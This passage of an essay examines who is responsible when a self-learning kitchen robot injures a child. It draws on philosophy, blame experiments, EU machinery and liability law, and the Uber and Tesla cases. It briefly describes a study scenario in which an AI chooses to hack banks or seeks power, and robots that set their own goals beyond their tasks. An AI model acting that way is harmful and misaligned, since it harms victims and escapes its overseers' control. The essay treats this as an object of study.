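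The manufacturer has second-order responsibility: it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. The responsibility gap consists of the pairs (*m*, *o*) = (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the manufacturer could have avoided both.

With more people, there can be a second-order gap, in which nobody is responsible for the first gap either. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once in turn, knowing the earlier choices, at least one of them is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. They assume that some combination of choices would have prevented the harm.

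The definition of responsibility in Jiang and Naumov's *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) is too strict in one respect. Most people would blame the manufacturer for the weak gripper, even though the owner could have caused the same injury in another way. The definition can also hold the wrong person responsible. In one of the paper's examples, Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry that couldn't stop in time hit his car. By the paper's definition, the uncle alone was responsible, because he could have avoided the collision by driving on. The definition accounts for control, but not for whether the person knew about the danger or did anything wrong.

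The same paper shows that the order of decisions affects who is responsible. Give-way signs, for example, help to establish which driver is responsible for a collision. But a set order of decisions can also make several people responsible at once, so that each blames the others.

The moral problem returns if the robot counts as one of the agents. It could have guaranteed the child's safety by leaving the glasses alone, so by this definition it is responsible and there is no formal gap in responsibility. But the parents can't meaningfully blame a robot. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

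Their proof also assumes that each agent acts only once, whereas the robot makes many choices every day. For repeated choices, they cite a result by Shi (2024) that somebody is still responsible at some order. That order could be as high as one less than the number of ways events could unfold, and responsibility that remote wouldn't mean much to the child's parents.

### Four gaps and their critics

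The parents may want an explanation as well as someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distinguish four gaps, which the kitchen robot can illustrate:

- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame for the injury, because everyone involved has a good excuse.
- **Moral accountability.** People can't explain their own part in what happened. The owner can't tell the parents why the robot was stacking glasses.
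- **Public accountability.** Citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. This could happen if a council supplied the robot to a disabled resident and the contractor refused to disclose how it chose its tasks.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who design, sell or use the robot don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to fulfil it. An engineer might care only about how many skills the robot learns and assume that safety is somebody else's job.

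Closing one gap doesn't necessarily close another. A record of the robot's learning-progress scores would explain why it picked up the glass, but it wouldn't show that anyone was to blame. The gap in active responsibility seems the most useful to work on, since people can close it before a child gets hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that large bureaucracies and companies already produce the culpability gap.

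Some philosophers don't think AI creates a special problem. Simpson and Müller (2016) compare learning machines with bridges, which sometimes collapse although nobody was careless. They would accept such machines if the risk is as low as technology allows and society limits the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but there is no settled standard for a machine whose behaviour keeps changing. If engineers set the standard alone, they would be judging themselves. This is a good argument for involving people other than engineers, but it doesn't show that the responsibility gap is permanent.

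Königs (2022) accepts that responsibility gaps can exist but asks why they are a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that gaps, like calamities, are undesirable by nature, so it makes no sense to speak of one that bothers nobody. This reply depends too much on the word "gap". Königs could describe the cases as harms for which nobody deserves blame and ask his question again. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give better reasons to worry. If designers can regularly avoid blame, they have less incentive to be careful, and angry victims may look for a scapegoat.

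*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed AI gap is either the problem of many hands or a question about whether groups can be responsible. This probably describes most commercial robots. But one person could build a learning robot alone and keep it in her own kitchen. If it hurt somebody despite all reasonable precautions, there might be nobody to blame, even though only one person was involved. Kiener (2025) takes the opposite view from Matthias and thinks AI leads to an abundance of responsible agents. That fits the case of the broken glass well if the designers, the manager and the owner could each have prevented it.

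According to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026), John Danaher even welcomes some responsibility gaps because they can relieve people of the burden of tragic moral choices. Winfield's robot, for example, had to choose between two other robots heading for a hole. If they had been people, a human rescuer might have felt guilty for years about the one she didn't save. But leaving the choice to a machine may be less welcome to the victim's family. Sparrow, writing about war, thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Danaher's argument also doesn't apply to a robot stacking wine glasses, because that task involves no tragic choice.

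Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) would shift attention from blame to control. They argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because some harms are blameless and people such as designers and regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They see the real problem as a control gap, in which a machine's control over its own behaviour isn't good enough to keep the risk acceptable. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also treats control separately, replacing the original concept of a responsibility gap with "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Focusing on control is useful for the kitchen robot because an engineer can look for poor control before anyone gets hurt.

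### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account of the control people should have on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because she chose to rely on the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

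The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. It must do so in possible situations as well as actual ones. For example, if a barefoot child is nearby, there is a good reason not to handle glass, and the robot should leave the glasses alone. If the child goes home, the robot should recognise that the reason no longer applies.

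Good behaviour alone doesn't show that a robot meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Similarly, the kitchen robot might always have been charging when the child visited, and so never have stacked glasses near her. If she came at a different time, it would carry on stacking.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can and can't do, and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does. The name refers to how philosophers trace responsibility back to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive.

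Users have to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have to make that check possible. The kitchen robot's manufacturer could show the owner what the robot has been practising and let her rule out certain objects. Asking her to approve every new goal on her phone might not help. If she taps "yes" forty times a day without looking, she is like an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't count that as meaningful control.

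A robot that chooses goals only by learning progress fails the tracking condition, because its score stays the same whether or not a child is in the room. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn more generally that meaningful human control may be impossible for systems that can reprogram themselves. But tracking doesn't require a person to choose each goal. A robot could decide to practise stacking and still respond to people's reasons by switching to plastic cups when a child comes in.

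Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, which is hard to show when a robot sets its own goals. If a robot only clears tables, testers can list the main reasons that bear on clearing tables and check its response to each. If it sets its own goals, the relevant reasons change with them. Nobody would test whether the robot respects the privacy of a diary until it had learned to turn pages. The robot could therefore meet the tracking condition for reasons that apply to almost any activity, such as a child standing nearby, but fail it for reasons that matter only to an activity nobody foresaw.

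Changing the robot's surroundings could make the condition easier to meet. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a self-driving car might remain under meaningful human control without supervision if it had its own lane and clear signs. The kitchen robot could practise with plastic cups in a locked utility room, where it would encounter few human reasons that it couldn't recognise. It would learn less there than in the kitchen.

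People can still disagree about whose reasons should count. Under the definition, the relevant people can include designers, lawmakers and others besides the owner. A system can also be under meaningful human control while serving bad goals. For example, a robot could perfectly follow the wishes of an owner who didn't care about children who visited.

If the manufacturer released the robot knowing that it failed either condition, the company's managers were at fault before the glass broke. If the robot met both conditions and a glass slipped anyway, the injury may be an accident, like the loss of the vehicle on Mars. Somebody could still owe the child's parents the cost of her stitches without being to blame.

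## How people and the law assign blame for robot actions

A court has to decide who pays to treat the child's cut foot, even if philosophers leave open whether anybody deserves blame for it. In the United States, juries often make that decision, and jurors bring their own intuitions about robots. Psychologists have studied these intuitions for about twenty years, mostly by describing an accident and asking people whom they blame.

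### Experiments on blaming robots

In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and less to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained itself, people blamed one another less but blamed the robot just as much.

Furlough, Stokes and Gillan (2019) asked 164 people to divide the blame for failures at work between a person, a robot and the surroundings. NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* reports that a robot without autonomy received almost as little blame as the surroundings, while an autonomous one received almost as much as the person. The university's press release says participants "usually blamed the robot" if it was autonomous, which seems a little strong because the person generally still got the most blame.

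People also blame robots they deal with in person. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie miscounted the results of a scavenger hunt and denied participants a $20 prize. Most of them argued with Robovie, and 65% later said the robot was at least partly to blame.

People can blame a machine more for an accident when it is called a "robot". Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, described accidents in 24 settings, such as a car factory where a metal rod pierces a worker's shoulder, without saying who was to blame. Half the descriptions mentioned an "autonomous robot", and the other half were identical except that they mentioned a "machine". On a seven-point scale, people blamed the robots 0.29 points more than the machines in the first experiment, with 145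 people, and 0.35 points more in the second, with 143. People in the first experiment also rated the manager in charge of safety, whom they blamed about equally in both versions.

In a third experiment, 282 people read about a military robot that fired its gun during a raid in which a girl was fatally wounded. People blamed a more sophisticated robot more than a simpler one, with ratings of 3.53 and 2.95. The commanding officer's rating stayed at about 5.0, so people did not blame the officer less when they blamed the robot more.

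### Whether it matters who chose the goal

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) compared a machine that chose its goal with one that chose only its method, which none of the experiments above did. The machine was AI software instead of a robot, and it hacked bank accounts in every version of the story. Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated the blame of the AI and its user separately, from 0 to 100.

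| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 47 | 87 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decided to seek power and chose hacking to pay for it | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the harmful method, but they did not blame it any more when it also chose the goal. If they reacted to the kitchen robot in the same way, they would blame it about equally for a shortcut it had learned while clearing the table and for stacking glasses unasked. However, the groups were too small to rule out a difference of several points, and the result may not apply to the kitchen robot because seeking power is very different from practising with wine glasses.

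Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack the banks. People rated that person's blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. In another version, the AI's developer had skipped security tests. Adding the developer lowered people's ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

### People who work with an AI

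In April 2026, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. They ran four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, made by a two-member team at a lender. The second member was either a person or an AI system, and the story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants then moved a slider to divide responsibility between the two.

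In the first study, participants imagined being on the team themselves. They took 47.8 points of responsibility out of 100 when their partner was an AI, and 40.8 when it was a colleague. Researchers often express such a gap as *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the answers:

*d* = (47.8 − 40.8) / 28.8 ≈ 0.24.

Across the four studies, the effect size *d* ranged from 0.24 to 0.71. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The effect appeared for both serious and minor mistakes, whether people judged themselves or somebody else.

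Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they see an AI as constrained by its instructions and role, and so expect the human to use judgement. In the second study, the human partner of an AI received about 12 points more responsibility than the human partner of a person, and ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of those points. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit. The results did not support two other explanations: that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, and that people think an AI has less of a mind.

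These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the comparisons differ. Furlough and colleagues found that an autonomous robot drew more blame than one operated by a person. Nyilasy and colleagues found that an AI drew less blame than a human colleague, whom people consider even more autonomous. In both cases, the party that seemed freer to choose got more of the blame.

It is less clear whether blaming a machine reduces the blame people place on humans. With a slider, participants can give one party more responsibility only by giving the other less. Dawtry and Callan used separate scales and found no such trade-off. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people in total, about cases where a human and a machine each acted independently. In the last study, more blame for one was associated with less for the other. People also blamed whichever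 party had broken a norm, human or machine.

### Why blame is a poor guide to desert

The accidents Dawtry and Callan described were the same whether the text mentioned a robot or a machine. The label changed whom people blamed, even though it had no bearing on who deserved blame. Participants in the lending studies likewise had no evidence against the human member of the team, even when they were that member.

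In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) are concerned that people often assign blame according to power and stereotypes. Their paper is a philosophical argument that draws on other people's experiments. In one experiment, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands but disliked female robots that did the same. Stedtler and Leventi worry that people could carry such reactions over to humans, so that women get more of the blame when they don't smooth over a problem. If the kitchen robot had a woman's voice, its owner might resent a refusal that she would accept from a robot with a man's voice.

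Stuart and Kneer note that philosophers generally consider it absurd to blame a robot, and warn that doing so could shift blame away from owners, users and designers. Popular opinion doesn't settle whether blaming a robot makes sense. But people's judgements aren't arbitrary, because Meier and colleagues' participants responded to norm violations, which are relevant to whether someone deserves blame. These judgements also have practical effects, because some of the people who make them will serve on juries.

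A juror who blames a robot for harm can't make it pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the share of blame that people assign to the machine. They gave 199 Americans stories about harm involving generative AI and asked them to divide the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. They then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again.

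About 36% of participants had given the AI some fault. One of them first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. This participant then cut the AI's share to zero, lowered the company's to 30%, and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the AI's share had gone to the company, the company would have had 55%. In many American states a victim's compensation falls in proportion to her own fault, so on a loss of $100,000 the victim would receive at most $75,000 instead of $90,000.

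In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some participants had scaled up everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for that, blame still shifted from the company to the victim or user in 27% of these answers. A family suing over a robot therefore has a reason to explain early in the trial who designed the robot's learning system.

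### Safety rules for machines that keep learning

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 contains rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term that includes machines that keep learning. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It exempts many electrical household appliances that come under other safety laws, so regulators would have to decide whether it covers a robot arm sold only for homes. The table shows what some of its requirements would mean if it covered such an arm.

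| Requirement | For the kitchen robot |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer assesses hazards that are foreseeable as an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour | It considers what the robot might practise with, including glass |
| The control system causes no actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space" | The robot stays in the kitchen and within its permitted activities |
| Neither the machine nor its operator can make hazardous changes to its settings, even during learning | The robot can't learn to raise its own speed limit |
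| Nothing the machine is holding falls or flies out | It doesn't drop wine glasses |
| People can correct the machine at all times, and nothing prevents it from stopping after a stop command | No drive to practise can outweigh the stop button |
| Where relevant, the machine communicates what it is going to do and why | It announces that it is about to stack glasses |

A robot that invents its own tasks does not easily meet the second requirement, which is that somebody define its task in advance. A manufacturer could define the task as "practises handling unbreakable objects on the counter", which resembles a purpose in Baldassarre and colleagues' framework and leaves the robot a choice of goals. "Learns whatever it can" would hardly limit the robot. The movement space is easier to define, and a keep-out zone or a safety filter could enforce it.

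The first requirement covers only evolution that the manufacturer intended and could foresee when it put the machine on the market, but critics of open-ended robots worry about unforeseen hazards. The rule against dropping things partly fills this gap because it applies whatever the robot is doing. Under the Regulation, if current technology doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet every objective fully, the design must come as close as possible.

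According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and keep evolving. A learning program that only chooses what to practise isn't a safety component, as long as a separate system prevents injuries. So manufacturers have a practical reason to keep safety functions out of the part that learns, and much of the engineering evidence also supports doing this.

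### The duty to judge the remaining risk acceptable

Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must identify risks, reduce them and make sure that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". Van Lier and colleagues hoped their conditions for acceptable misalignment would make this duty more precise. The provider makes the judgement first, and the Act sets no numerical limit on how much damage or injury is acceptable.

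The duty doesn't apply yet. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amendment the EU published in July 2026 postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products to 2 August 2028.

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the same amendment will move the high-risk requirements for AI with a safety function in a machine into the Machinery Regulation, so that a manufacturer needn't go through two assessments. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, they must reflect a chapter of the AI Act that includes Article 9, so the duty to judge the remaining risk should still apply, although its exact wording for robots doesn't exist yet.

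### Liability when a learning product hurts someone

In the EU, people injured by a defective product get compensation mainly through product liability law, since safety rules don't provide it by themselves. The manufacturer must pay even if it took every reasonable care, a rule called strict liability. A new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Robots already sold by then stay under the previous directive, from 1985.

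The new directive expressly treats software as a product, so the company that supplied the robot's learning program may be liable as well as the company that built the arm. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

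This largely answers the legal version of Matthias's worry. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. A manufacturer might be tempted to argue this if its robot learned to stack glasses months after the sale. The new directive restricts that defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. Manufacturers can still, in principle, argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may exclude this defence, and it wouldn't help much with a robot that drops glass.

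The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
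- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people suing over someone's fault, such as a user's carelessness, by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because EU countries and the Parliament were unlikely to agree. Claims against a robot's owner therefore still depend on each country's negligence law.

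### Making the robot itself liable

In May 2016 a draft report for the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", with duties that included making good any damage they caused. In 2017 the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider the idea. Many robotics and legal experts objected, the Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems don't need legal personality.

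A robot that owed compensation would need money or insurance, and somebody would have to provide it. Otherwise, someone who won a claim against an electronic person would collect nothing. If the law limited claims to what the robot owned, companies could use robots to protect their own assets. A similar problem arose with New York taxis in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), in which a pedestrian had been hit by a cab whose owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with only two cabs and the minimum insurance.

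### Two cases about cars

No court seems to have decided a case about a robot that hurt someone while pursuing a goal it had set for itself. The closest decided cases involve cars that controlled their own movements but drove where people wanted them to go.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. A safety operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone.

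US accident investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, so no court divided the civil liability. The criminal outcome fits a pattern that Nguyen and colleagues take from the researcher Madeleine Elish, in which the nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" and absorbs responsibility for a system the operator only partly controls.

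The second case ended differently for the manufacturer. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do.

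In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant's conduct. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

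Both cars had a person at the wheel whose job was to watch the road. The kitchen robot practises while its owner is at work, so nobody has the job of watching it, and its manufacturer would find it harder to argue that someone else should have been paying attention.

### Who would pay for the child's stitches

Suppose the manufacturer sold the kitchen robot in the EU in 2027. The child's parents would probably sue the manufacturer first, because they wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. They would need her medical records, evidence that glass from the robot's gripper cut her, and an argument that a household robot shouldn't practise with glass around a barefoot child. If the Machinery Regulation applied, the dropped glass might be evidence that the robot broke a safety rule, and the court could then presume that the robot was defective.

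The parents would also want to know why the robot picked up the glass. The Machinery Regulation requires some machines to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, but only so that authorities can check compliance. It doesn't require a record of how the robot chose its goal. If the manufacturer kept the robot's learning-progress scores anyway, the court could order the manufacturer to disclose them.

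To win against the owner, the parents would generally have to show that she failed to take reasonable care. The robot's reason for handling the glass would matter more in this claim. No court has ruled on such a robot, so the assessments below are predictions.

| Why the robot had the glass | Claim against the manufacturer | Claim against the owner |
|---|---|---|
| She told it to carry the glasses to the table | Strong if the gripper was faulty | Strong, because she could have looked for the child first |
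| She told it to clear the table, and it had learned to push four glasses at once | Strong, because the robot learned a dangerous method | Fairly strong, because she knew it would move glass near the child |
| It was practising stacking, and nobody had given it a task | Strong, because its design led it to handle glass for no useful purpose | Weak, unless the manual told her to lock the glasses away or turn off practice during visits |

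So a self-set goal tends to move liability towards the manufacturer. If the manufacturer and the owner were both liable under the EU rules, the parents could recover the full amount from the manufacturer, which could then try to get some of it back from the owner.

In the United States the result would depend on the state. The parents might have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as a robot that practises with plastic cups. Suppose the jury put the loss at $10,000 and assigned 70% of the fault to the manufacturer and 30% to the owner, who has no money or insurance. In a state where each defendant pays only for its own share, the family would collect $7,000. Under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, the family could collect all $10,000 from the manufacturer. A juror who wanted to blame the robot for part of the accident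 would have to assign that part to someone else, and Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that some of it could go to the owner.

The robot's other accidents would be harder to claim for. The new EU directive has no minimum for property damage, so the owner could claim for her two wine glasses if she proved a defect, but hardly anyone would go to court over them. The guest whose bag the robot emptied onto the floor could not claim under the directive if her things were undamaged, because an invasion of privacy alone doesn't count as damage. She would have to rely on privacy law instead.
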